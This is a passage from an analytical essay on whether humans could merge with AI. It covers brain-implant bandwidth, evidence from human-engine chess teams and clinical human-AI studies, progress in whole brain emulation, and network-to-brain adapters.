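The same implants would pick up words that the user had considered and rejected. Jiang therefore argues that a decoded signal counts as something a person has said only if the person selects and confirms it. But confirming takes time, which brings back the limit of about 10 bits per second. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) reaches a similar result with a simple mathematical model. In the model, the machine can grow without limit, but information can flow between it and the brain only as fast as the brain can process it, and this also limits the decisions the person can genuinely consent to. The model includes no data and assumes that consent has to happen in the brain. Even so, anyone who wants to merge faces a choice between checking what the AI does with their thoughts and letting it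 act on thoughts they have not checked.

A device that needed no messages in either direction would be an exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain that works with it as the brain's own regions work with one another. The brain's wiring suggests that an exocortex might need only a few large connections in the right places, whereas Alexander assumes that engineers would have to rewire every section of the brain. About a million nerve fibres carry everything a person sees with one eye, and the rest of the brain uses this information without a separate connection to the eye. Roughly 200 million fibres join the two halves of the brain, which ordinarily work as one.

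Even so, current implants are far from this. Neuralink's has about 1,000 electrodes, and the company plans to reach 3,000. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so 1,000 electrodes is one for every 100 million. The optic nerve has about a thousand times as many fibres as the implant has electrodes, and the brain learned to use those fibres in infancy. An adult would have to learn to use an exocortex from scratch, and the AI would have to learn that particular brain. P2 is therefore right that merging with an AI is much harder than building a BCI, even if Alexander exaggerates how much rewiring it would take.

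Supporters of merger are right that we can learn little about an exocortex from precedent. But that argument doesn't apply to implants that send typed or spoken commands to an AI, because healthy people can already do that with a phone, usually faster.

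## Whether a person joined to an AI would outperform the AI alone

According to P3, even if engineers built an exocortex, a person using one would soon do worse than the same AI working alone. Alexander's evidence is that teams of grandmasters and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but now, as he wrote on Astral Codex Ten, "the human no longer adds anything".

### Chess after Deep Blue

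In 1985, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that evaluated 200 million moves a second. Kasparov wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that contests between people and computers had been interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the computers were too weak before that and too strong afterwards.

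Kasparov proposed that people and engines play as partners instead of opponents. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a PC running an engine during their games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The match with computers ended 3–3. The engines caught both players' tactical blunders, so Kasparov's better calculation no longer gave him an advantage. This was only one match, but it suggests that some differences between people disappear when they work with similar machines.

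In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament. They were unusually good at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions.

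The people in these teams mainly guided the engines rather than finding better moves themselves. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, they usually decided which engine to follow when the engines disagreed. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* adds that they saved the computer time by ruling out sets of moves.

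The teams' advantage may have been smaller than the 2005 result suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger 2013 engine to grade 850 performances from the eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, and about as many by engines alone. The teams more often chose the move that the 2013 engine rated best, and they took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. When Regan ranked the performances by the average size of their mistakes, the teams did slightly worse than the engines, mainly because one series of engine matches was played at a slower pace. Perhaps much of the human contribution was using limited time well.

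Writers disagree about when the advantage ended. Cowen thought teams were still generally better in 2008, but less and less often after that. avturchin, in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the writer Gwern as saying that the era of "centaurs", a common name for these teams, "lasted barely a decade". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, people stopped being able to help in 2020. Some operators still seemed to matter in 2014. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reported that Anson Williams and his helpers won a two-month freestyle event with 30 entrants. Williams had been winning such events since 2007, which would be unlikely if the person made no difference. Choosing between engines later became useful again because newer engines work on quite different principles, but according to Marginal Revolution, a program now makes the choice.

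### The objection from correspondence chess

Correspondence chess looks like an exception. Players have days to think about each move and may consult engines, yet some have much higher ratings than others. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a question on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people help by telling the computer which openings to analyse. An engine cannot examine every possible game, so good advice about where to look could be valuable.

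A person working with an AI could certainly outperform the AI alone at one time. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which a well-known book recommended castling on move 21. The engines of the time also favored castling, because it left White a pawn ahead. Jon Edwards saw that Black could then block the position and draw, so he moved a rook instead and reached an ending he could win. In 2017, he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move that engines had missed because it seemed to lose a piece unless they searched deeply.

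Edwards thinks that engines based on neural networks have nearly ended such wins. He became the 32nd world correspondence champion with only two wins in the final. According to a reply on LessWrong, one came when an opponent entered a move by mistake and the other when an opponent left the tournament. In his hardest game, Edwards spent nearly 40 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He believes no engine would have found this plan, but the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

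Draws were even more common in the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counts 126 draws and ten wins in 136 games, and all ten wins resulted from a former champion's sudden death. Ten players shared the title. Tani (2026), in the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, found that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all in draws. About 95 per cent of correspondence games now end in draws, according to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026). Austin Lockwood, an official of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, told the Gazette that strong players have trouble winning even against weaker ones.

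Ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they look. A draw between two players with similar ratings barely changes either rating, so a high rating may mostly reflect wins from the years when engines were worse. The federation adopted a new rating system in 2023, partly because the old one did not account for stronger players drawing more often.

Still, a long run of draws does not prove that people add nothing. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough. If they are right, a team slightly better than a lone engine would have almost no way to show it. A commenter on LessWrong proposes a direct test, in which Edwards and his computers would play an ordinary engine operated by a novice. In November 2025, thirteen strong correspondence players were due to start a tournament that splits the points for some draws 3–1 in favour of the side with more material left.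 Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, hopes this scoring will separate players whom ordinary scoring leaves level. The tournament may show that some teams are better than others, but it does not include a match against an engine alone.

Chess, then, supports the claim that a human no longer makes the best engines noticeably better. P3 is a stronger claim, because it predicts that the combination will be worse. Someone who always plays the engine's first choice will do exactly as well as the engine. To do worse, the person has to overrule it when it is right or slow it down. A person would be too slow for some work. A commenter on LessWrong points out that automated share trading can require reactions within 10 milliseconds, whereas a person needs about 250. Another replies that speed hardly matters when a company is deciding whom to hire, since it will take months to find out whether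 the choice was good.

### Teams in medicine, software and other work

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, all from before mid-2023, that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations did significantly better at creating something, such as a piece of writing, than at making decisions, where they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone.

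When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI usually improved the result, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

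A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the AI gets a share *p* of the answers right. The person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but also spoils a share *f* of its correct answers by overruling them. The team beats the AI only if

*c* × (1 − *p*) > *f* × *p*

If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, the person has to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct a mistake as to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, just for the pair to match the AI alone. The ratio rises to 19 when the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and to 99 at 99 per cent. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to get wrong, so a person whose judgement stays the same goes from helping to doing harm, which is roughly what P3 predicts.

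In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and the rest scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors could have scored much higher by deferring to the model more often, although they had no way of knowing that at the time.

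*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested nearly 1,300 members of the British public. Given a full description of an illness, chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who talked to the same chatbots about the same illnesses named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who had no chatbot. The chatbot users often left out details that the chatbot needed, or ignored a correct suggestion in its reply. But the comparison overstates how well a chatbot would do alone, because real patients don't arrive with a complete written description, and somebody has to notice and report their symptoms.

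People still seem to be needed in software development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. This suggests that programming has not yet reached the point that chess reached years ago. The figure does not measure how much the people contributed, since redesigning a whole program and correcting one line would both count. To test P3, the company would have to give the same tasks to the AI alone and compare the results.

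Some of the steering may also have nothing to do with skill. A programmer who tells an AI what to build is partly telling it what the company wants, much as a family tells an architect how many bedrooms it needs. The AI would need this information even if it wrote perfect code. A chess engine needs no such instructions because the rules of chess define winning. This is one reason to expect people to remain useful for longer in most work than they did in chess.

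### What a direct connection might change

In all of these cases, the person and the AI communicated through a screen, and the person read the AI's answer and decided what to do. An exocortex would work without such messages, so it might avoid some of the failures. It might pick up a symptom that a patient had felt but not thought worth mentioning. It might also let people sense how sure the AI was, just as they can sense whether they know a name or are guessing it. They would then be better at deciding when to overrule it, which in the formula means a higher *c* and a lower *f*. This is untested because nobody has such an implant.

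A better connection only helps, however, if the person knows something the AI has missed. Correspondence chess is the most useful evidence here. Players have days for each move, which is plenty of time to tell an engine what they think, even at 10 bits per second, and they still hardly ever win. Chess therefore supports P3 better than the medical studies do, because in those people and AI failed to share information.

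Supporters of merger could answer that the human half would improve too. Someone who had lived with an exocortex for years might see things in a chess position that no grandmaster sees today. But engineers who understood the brain well enough to make this possible could probably build the same improvement into an AI without a brain. The combination would stay ahead only if living brains did something useful that engineers cannot reproduce, and chess provides no evidence that they do.

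### People who do not need to beat the AI

Perhaps the best reply to P3 is that many people who might want to merge have no interest in beating the best AI. Someone might want to speak a grandparent's language, or to follow a mathematical proof they now have to take on trust. An AI that does these things better is no substitute for being able to do them oneself, just as a recording of a great pianist is no substitute for being able to play. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* similarly warns against assuming that people have no reason to do something once an AI can do it.

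Chess supports this. Entries for the preliminary round of the correspondence world championship rose by almost 23 per cent in 2026, although every finished game in the current final was a draw. Kasparov describes how engines gave children a top-level opponent at home and helped countries with few coaches to produce prodigies. These players train with an engine and then compete without it, so the skill they gain is their own. They also gain it without surgery, so someone who wants to become more capable would still need a reason to choose an implant over a good AI teacher on a screen.

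Another aim is to understand and check what AIs do. A checker does not always need to be as capable as the system it checks, because confirming an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone who knows the rules can verify a checkmate that they would never have found, but not every good move is so easy to check. The Algorithmic Bridge says that people could at first understand chess engines' best play even though they could no longer match it, and that later they could not understand it either. An exocortex might help a person follow more, but if the AI under inspection supplied it, the person's feeling of having understood could come from that AI. People would do better to use a separate system that they had more reason to trust, even a less capable one.

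A person joined to an AI can be worse than the AI alone at finding the answer, and the combination can still be worth having if its purpose is for a person to understand the answer or decide whether to act on it. Buterin's hope that brain-computer interfaces will preserve human agency doesn't require people to outperform the AI, but it does depend on their being able to use that agency well. If each decision they make worsens the result, they will have to accept worse results to keep control, and others may not be willing to do the same.

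If this reply is right, P3 still shows that merger is unlikely to let people keep up with the most capable AIs for long, which is what Musk and Altman want from it. An employer who cared only about results would eventually have no reason to choose a merged worker over the AI alone. But P3 does not show that people will decline to merge, unless beating AI is the only reason they would do it. To reach that conclusion, Alexander has to rely on the claims that an implant would bring little benefit and would be difficult to build.

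Even the eccentric rich people he expects to merge would have an advantage over other people, and parents already pay private tutors for much smaller advantages.

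## Why connecting to a brain run on a computer might be easy

Alexander's claims that an implant would bring little benefit and be difficult to build are about living brains. The argument from emulation involves no implant, because the brain is moved onto a computer before it is connected to an AI. Its first two premises are that a computer can run a human brain (E1) and that a two-way connection between a brain run this way and an AI is trivial (E2). The evidence for E1 so far comes from brains much smaller than a human's, and much of the evidence for E2 comes from joining artificial neural networks together.

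### The steps of whole brain emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, published in 2008 by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at the University of Oxford, describes a procedure for mapping a brain. Researchers now use much the same procedure on small animals. They preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its cells in place, then cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, thousands of times thinner than a sheet of paper, and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

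The next step is to infer how each cell behaves, such as how much input it needs before it fires and whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. A computer then runs the model, updating every neuron from moment to moment and exchanging signals with a real or simulated body. The slicing destroys the brain, so a person would have to be dead already or die in the process.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that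 it didn't. The argument from emulation needs a program that meets this standard, because a chatbot that imitates a person is already an AI, and connecting it to another AI would not connect a human to an AI.

### From worms to mice

A wiring diagram was not enough to simulate the brain of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had the diagram since 1986, but *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes whole-brain simulation of the worm as having only recently begun to succeed, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours.

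Work on the fruit fly has since given better results. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a map of one adult female's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. Each neuron added up its inputs, gradually lost some of the total, and fired when the total reached a threshold. They took the settings for this rule unchanged from an earlier model and trained nothing. They then connected the network to a simulated body with two hand-written rules. One used smells and approaching objects to set the activity of the sensory neurons, and the other used the activity of the leg motor neurons to set how the fly walked.

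The simulated flies had to find 32 sources of odour behind walls, and they reached 95 per cent of them. When Minnick and colleagues shuffled the wiring, so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners, the flies reached 18 per cent. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2 per cent. The flies could also learn. Weakening certain synapses, as dopamine does in a real fly, made them turn away from an odour they had previously approached. Much of this behaviour therefore follows from the wiring, even in a model that treats every neuron as the same kind of device.

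The model's failures are more useful for judging what a human brain would need. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and seven met criteria set in advance. In the model, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jump muscle, because in a real fly the two cells also communicate through an electrical junction that the map leaves out. The pathway worked once the researchers added a substitute for the junction by hand. The model also failed to reproduce how a real fly identifies smells, which is by the pattern of activity when an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the neurons in one part of the brain. Each of two test odours activated 68 per cent of those neurons in the model, and the two patterns were almost the same. The researchers had to cut one class of synapses to 15 per cent of its original strength to fix this.

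A fly can evidently find food despite errors like these, but people would expect an emulated person to recognise friends and remember a career.

Other researchers train the model to make up for what the map leaves out. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly's connectome as the layout for a controller and trained it to move a simulated body. Training can produce good walking, but then it is harder to tell whether the controller produces walking the same way a fly's brain does. Computing power is no longer an obstacle at this scale, since *FPGAFly* (2026) ran a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single chip.

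Mice are much harder. In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded activity from about 75,000 neurons in it while the mouse watched videos. Zanichelli and colleagues call such matched records of structure and activity exceptionally rare. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than the mapped piece.

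Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading of the traced neurons would add $7–21 billion. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 1,200 times as many. At the same prices per neuron, imaging would cost roughly $250–370 billion and proofreading $9–26 trillion.

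Nobody will pay that, but better software should bring down the cost of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the price of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to reduce it further by giving neurons molecular labels, so that software can tell which fragments belong to the same cell. Eon Systems, a start-up, is working towards emulating a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

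The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* website suggests that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now see human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", though it is probably a few decades away.

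### What a map of a human brain would leave out

Researchers disagree about how much molecular detail an emulation needs. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan to produce human uploads before 2040, the researcher known as davidad gives the usual argument for ignoring most of it. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can drift only across the narrow gap at a synapse, so all other fast signalling must be electrical. Electrical signals in the brain depend on voltage differences across cell membranes. An emulation should therefore need to reproduce only what happens at membranes and synapses, and could leave out the DNA and most of the cell's internal machinery.

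davidad accepts this but thinks many people draw the wrong conclusion, that the shapes of the cells and their connections are enough. Membranes contain many kinds of protein, which affect how easily a neuron fires and how it responds to signals. An electron microscope shows very little about which proteins are where. davidad thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that measuring them would be a serious obstacle. He put the chance at about 30 per cent for glia, the brain's other main type of cell.

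The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that a computer could look up a neuron's behaviour instead of measuring it, because the human brain may have only a few hundred types of neuron and a cell's shape may show its type. davidad doubts this because learning changes individual synapses, so two cells of the same type could store different memories. He allows that a synapse's size might indicate its strength well enough for a scan to recover the memories from shape alone.

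The dispute also affects how powerful the computer must be. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling a human brain as simple spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which the fastest supercomputers have reached since 2022. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches would take about 10²², and including much of the chemistry would take about 10²⁵. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simplified simulations have approached the scale of a human brain, though storing data and moving it between chips are now bigger problems than calculation.

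The commenter who proposed the argument from emulation expects AI to fill in what the scan misses. This should work well for anything that varies little between people. If every neuron of a certain shape has similar proteins, an AI could learn the pattern from other brains. The approach is much less promising for memories, because part of what someone remembers may depend on proteins that the scan did not record. If nothing in the scan correlates with those proteins, an AI can only supply what a similar person might remember, which is the same fault that the language model trained on a diary has.

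davidad expects computer vision and mathematical modelling to be the easiest parts of the research for AI to automate, and building and maintaining large numbers of microscopes to be the hardest. In the same discussion, Sandberg worries that researchers will keep adjusting a model's settings until even a bad model fits the data well. To catch this, they would have to compare the model with recordings from the living brain, but no one has yet recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, let alone a human's.

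However, E1 is the claim that a computer can run a human brain, with no deadline. Neurons are physical systems, and nothing researchers have found in them seems impossible to calculate. The fly results also suggest that a model can be wrong in many details and still behave sensibly. E1 is probably true, but nobody yet knows how much of a particular person's brain a model has to include for a computer to run that brain.

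### What becomes easy once a computer runs the brain

A program that runs a brain has to store the state of every part of the model as numbers and update them. Anyone who controls the computer can therefore read or change any of these numbers. They can also copy all of them to a file, which would allow experiments that are impossible on a living person. The table compares a brain run on a computer with a living brain.

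| Task | Living brain with an implant | Brain run on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Read activity | Up to a few thousand neurons near the electrodes | Every neuron in the model |
| Change activity | Current usually affects many cells at once | Any chosen cell or synapse |
| Install the connection | Surgery, then scarring that can weaken the signal | A change to the software |
| Add a connection between distant areas | Another implant | A new entry in the wiring list |
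| Undo a mistake | Often impossible | Restore a saved version |
| Compare two designs | One after the other | On two copies at the same time |
| Wait for a slow AI | The person notices the delay | Pause the brain |

The amount of data is large but manageable. Suppose the computer reports, for every millisecond, whether each of 86 billion neurons fired. That takes one bit per neuron per millisecond:

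86 × 10⁹ neurons × 1,000 bits per second = 8.6 × 10¹³ bits per second

Recording whether each of a simulated brain's 86 billion neurons fired in each millisecond would produce about 10.8 terabytes per second. An implant with 1,000 electrodes, recording one bit per electrode at the same rate, would produce 125 kilobytes per second, about 86 million times less. A single high-end AI chip can already read about 8 terabytes per second from its own memory. Since most neurons are silent in any given millisecond, the data would also compress well. If each fired once a second on average, about 0.12 terabytes per second would be enough.

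A connection would rarely need all of this. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) suggests that joining two minds might take roughly as many connections as there are fibres between the two halves of one brain, or about 200 million. At one bit per millisecond each, they would carry 25 gigabytes per second. Ordinary links between computer parts can handle that, whereas a surgeon has no way to attach 200 million wires to a living brain.

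Saving a version would also be practical. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so at four bytes each, a copy would take up about 400 terabytes, enough to fill about a dozen large hard drives. A model that included more chemistry would take up more space.

If emulated people can suffer, however, testing a hundred designs on a hundred copies could harm a hundred people. It isn't clear that deleting the failed copies would make up for that harm. Anyone who took this risk seriously would have to work more slowly than the technology allowed.

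### Access without understanding

The commenter calls further connection trivial because it only requires reading and writing bits. This is a good reason to think that *access* would be trivial. A *useful connection* requires more, because the AI has to get something from the signals and the person has to gain something in return. A *deep merger*, in which the person and the AI become a single mind, would require still more. E3 depends on useful connections, because people would connect for an advantage only if the connection gave them one.

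Some useful connections would be trivial to make. As mishka and Helm-Burger point out, a digital human could communicate with an AI through emulated senses, for example by reading text displayed to their emulated eyes and replying on a keyboard that exists only in software. But someone with a laptop can already exchange text with an AI. To do better, the AI would have to use the activity inside the brain, which requires understanding that activity as well as reading it.

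In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much complete access to a system helps in understanding it. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers, as it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. They could record all 3,510 of its transistors at every moment. Engineers designed the chip, so its workings are known, and Jonas and Kording could check their findings against them.

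Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip running Donkey Kong and other games. For example, they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study people with damage to one part of the brain. Some transistors were essential for Donkey Kong but not for the other games. These transistors performed simple operations that Donkey Kong happened to rely on, but researchers who saw the same result in a brain might have concluded that they had found the cells for playing the game. Jonas and Kording found many patterns in the data, but the patterns did not explain how the chip processed information.

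An emulated brain would have tens of millions of times as many parts, and researchers would have no designer to consult. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes what its source code might look like, a list giving the properties of neuron 782384364 and every other neuron. According to the post, researchers probably couldn't produce a working emulation like this without first understanding the brain. If they succeeded, they could change any entry in the list, but they wouldn't know what the change would do to the person.

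Jonas and Kording's result is a strong objection to designing a connection by hand, but a weaker one to training it. Speech implants already use trained connections to read from the brain, and an emulation would make it possible to train connections that write to it as well. Engineers could save an emulated brain and run two copies. They could tell one that the restaurant bill comes to £84, tell the other nothing, and compare the two to see what had changed. The first comparison would be hard to interpret, because the difference would also include the memory of hearing the sentence. After many thousands of comparisons with different facts, a program might learn to produce the change directly.

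Zanichelli and colleagues note that some tools for simulating brains now support automatic differentiation, the method engineers use to train neural networks. It calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the result. Engineers could use it, instead of trial and error, to find which changes to a brain's inputs would bring it closer to a desired state. They would still need a way to recognise that state, and nobody has trained a connection of this kind, even on a fly.

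### Adapters between networks

In the 2023 essay *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that an AI and a brain might need only a small translator between them. Neural networks represent words, images and ideas as long lists of numbers called embeddings, in which similar things have similar lists. Millidge suspects that brains do something comparable, and that a fairly simple formula could convert one kind of list into the other. The formula might even be mostly linear, so that each number in the new list would be a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. He thinks the only fundamental obstacle is how much data a device can read from the brain and write to it. Millidge was writing about implants, but a brain run on a computer would not have that obstacle.

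Artificial networks provide some good evidence. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2023), Merullo and colleagues took a network trained on images and a language model trained only on text. They left both unchanged and trained a single linear layer to convert the output of the first into input for the second. The language model could then describe pictures. Jha and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), translating between the embeddings of different text models without training on matching pairs.

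These adapters can pass on only what the first network already represents. Merullo and colleagues compared image networks trained with different amounts of help from language. All of them passed on visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, but the one trained without any language was worse at conveying whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant. An adapter between a person and an AI could have the same problem with thoughts that have no close equivalent in the AI, which are presumably the thoughts a person would most want to convey by something better than words.

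A reader of Millidge's essay asked for evidence that brains use linear representations at all. There is now some evidence that representations in brains and AI models overlap. According to *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), AI systems can connect activity spread across the brain with the representations inside language and vision models. But predicting one from the other does not prove that writing the AI's representation into the brain would make the person think the corresponding thought. Nobody has the hardware to test this, so *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* used a language model's internals to imitate human-AI integration instead.

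Brains also change as they learn, whereas Merullo and colleagues kept their networks fixed. Aeon's *How might telepathy actually work outside the realm of sci-fi?* doubts that a person's mental state would be readable even by the same person a year later. An adapter would therefore have to keep learning. This would be easier with an emulation, where the program could track every synapse as it changed, than with an implant, which records from few neurons and may lose some of them.

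Another reader of the essay argued that this difference favours emulation over implants. Millidge hopes that people will one day download skills, but the reader replied that living neurons cannot form new connections quickly enough for this, so the skill would have to go into an artificial part of the brain. The reader then asked why people wouldn't make the whole brain artificial.

### Whether a brain could tell the AI's signals from its own

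The writer William Benzon thinks proposals like these misunderstand how brains acquire meaning. He made this objection in a working paper, *Direct Brain-to-Brain Thought Transfer* (2020), and developed it in *Direct brain-to-brain communication, redux* (2026). He is objecting to a direct link between two people. Spikes from another person's brain are physically just like the receiving brain's own. The brain can tell which ordinary movements it caused because it keeps a copy of the command and feels the body move. It has nothing similar for another person's thoughts, so it could not tell which activity to interpret as a message.

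Benzon accepts that brains can learn to use new signals and that interfaces with feedback work. Somebody with an implant tries to move a cursor, sees where it goes and tries again. He denies that a link between brains would allow this kind of trial and error. The receiver could not act on the signal and find out whether they had understood it, and without success and failure, he argues, "learning has nothing to converge on".

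Feedback does matter, but it would not be hard to provide. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a 2026 post, proposes that two people talk to each other while a trained translator passes signals between their brains. The receiver says what they think the message was, and the sender corrects them. In one example, the sender transmits the structure of a molecule, the receiver takes it for caffeine, and they sort out the difference in words. The post also suggests marking signals so that the receiver can tell whose thought they are getting. It still gives the idea about a 45 per cent chance of failing even with good enough hardware, and it treats psychosis as a serious risk. A commenter pointed out that one study it relied on had only asked people to say one of ten set phrases.

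Cochlear implants also count against the claim about spikes. An implant causes spikes in the hearing nerve that look like any others, yet users learn to hear them as sounds from outside. The signals arrive along a particular nerve and change when the user turns their head or someone else stops talking. An emulated brain could have a similar input reserved for the AI.

Attempts to link human brains provide only limited evidence that connecting to a brain run on a computer would be easy. Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans* describes an experiment in which two people told a third whether to rotate a piece in a game, through magnetic pulses sent to the third person's brain. According to Communications of the ACM, the groups were right 81.25 per cent of the time, and the receivers learned which sender was more reliable. People can therefore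 learn how far to trust a signal delivered straight to the brain. But the receivers already knew what the signal was about, and it carried only a yes or a no.

A pair of conjoined twins whose brains are connected may be a better example. *Brain-Brain communication*, a discussion on LessWrong, cites evidence that each twin can sense what the other is sensing, although nobody designed a code for them. It predicts that the main difficulty for BCIs will be the amount of data rather than translation. However, the twins' brains have been connected since before birth, so they may have learned to share sensations as infants in a way that an adult could not.

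Benzon's objection is weaker still against a connection between an emulated person and an AI. If two human brains were connected, both would have to learn slowly, but engineers can retrain an AI until its signals are useful to the person. The AI can also set tasks with right and wrong answers, such as arithmetic, which supply the feedback that Benzon asks for. He is right that the connection would not work immediately. Making it useful would probably take months of training and testing, perhaps less if the computer could run the brain faster than a biological one. That is more work than "trivial" suggests, but far easier than doing the same with electrodes.

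### From a connection to a single mind

Sotala and Valpola give the most detailed argument that a connection could become a deep merger. They imagine an exocortex that joins the brain so closely that the two share one stream of attention. They first argue that the whole cortex seems to process information in much the same way. When surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area began to process vision. Adults can also learn to interpret unfamiliar inputs. People wearing a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of touch on the tongue feel tickling at first and later report something like seeing. If the cortex can learn to interpret almost any structured input, engineers might not need to translate an exocortex's signals for it.

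Their second point is that attention arises from the connections between brain areas, without a central controller. At any moment, each area of the cortex has several possible things to represent, and these compete. Support from neighbouring areas helps one of them win, so different areas tend to settle on the same object. When surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy, the halves can behave like separate minds, although researchers dispute whether they really are. Sotala and Valpola infer that adding enough connections would do the reverse and make separate minds behave like one. An exocortex that followed the same rules as the cortex would join the competition, and the person's attention would come to cover both the brain and the exocortex.

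In *The Future of the Mind* (2025), the neurologist Steven Novella reaches the same conclusion. He pictures a silicon "third hemisphere" that works with the two biological ones as part of one mind.

Sotala and Valpola admit that adult brains adapt less well than young ones. An adult who loses the area that handles colour may never see colour again, though a small child with the same damage probably would. They suggest adding new areas to the exocortex over time, so that part of it is always ready to learn. With an emulation, engineers might also make the brain's own synapses as changeable as a child's, but that could let new learning overwrite what the person already knew. Emulation would also remove the difficulty of the fibre count, which Sotala and Valpola saw in 2012 as a matter of scaling up existing technology.

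A larger problem is that their exocortex is not much like today's AI. It is designed to work like human cortex, which is why they expect it to join in the brain's competition for attention. Someone who added one would have a bigger brain but would not necessarily have merged with an AI. A language model works differently and may have been trained to pursue aims of its own. A small adapter could carry information between it and the brain without making them attend to the same things or share aims, just as a telephone line connects two people without merging them. An exocortex might serve as a go-between, but we would still have to ask whether its own link to the AI merged the two.

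If the brain were software, engineers could do the rewiring that Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten without surgery, and reverse it if it went wrong. But they would still have to know which changes would turn two agents into one, and no experiment on brains or artificial networks has yet shown how to merge agents this way.

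## Whether the person would survive the merger

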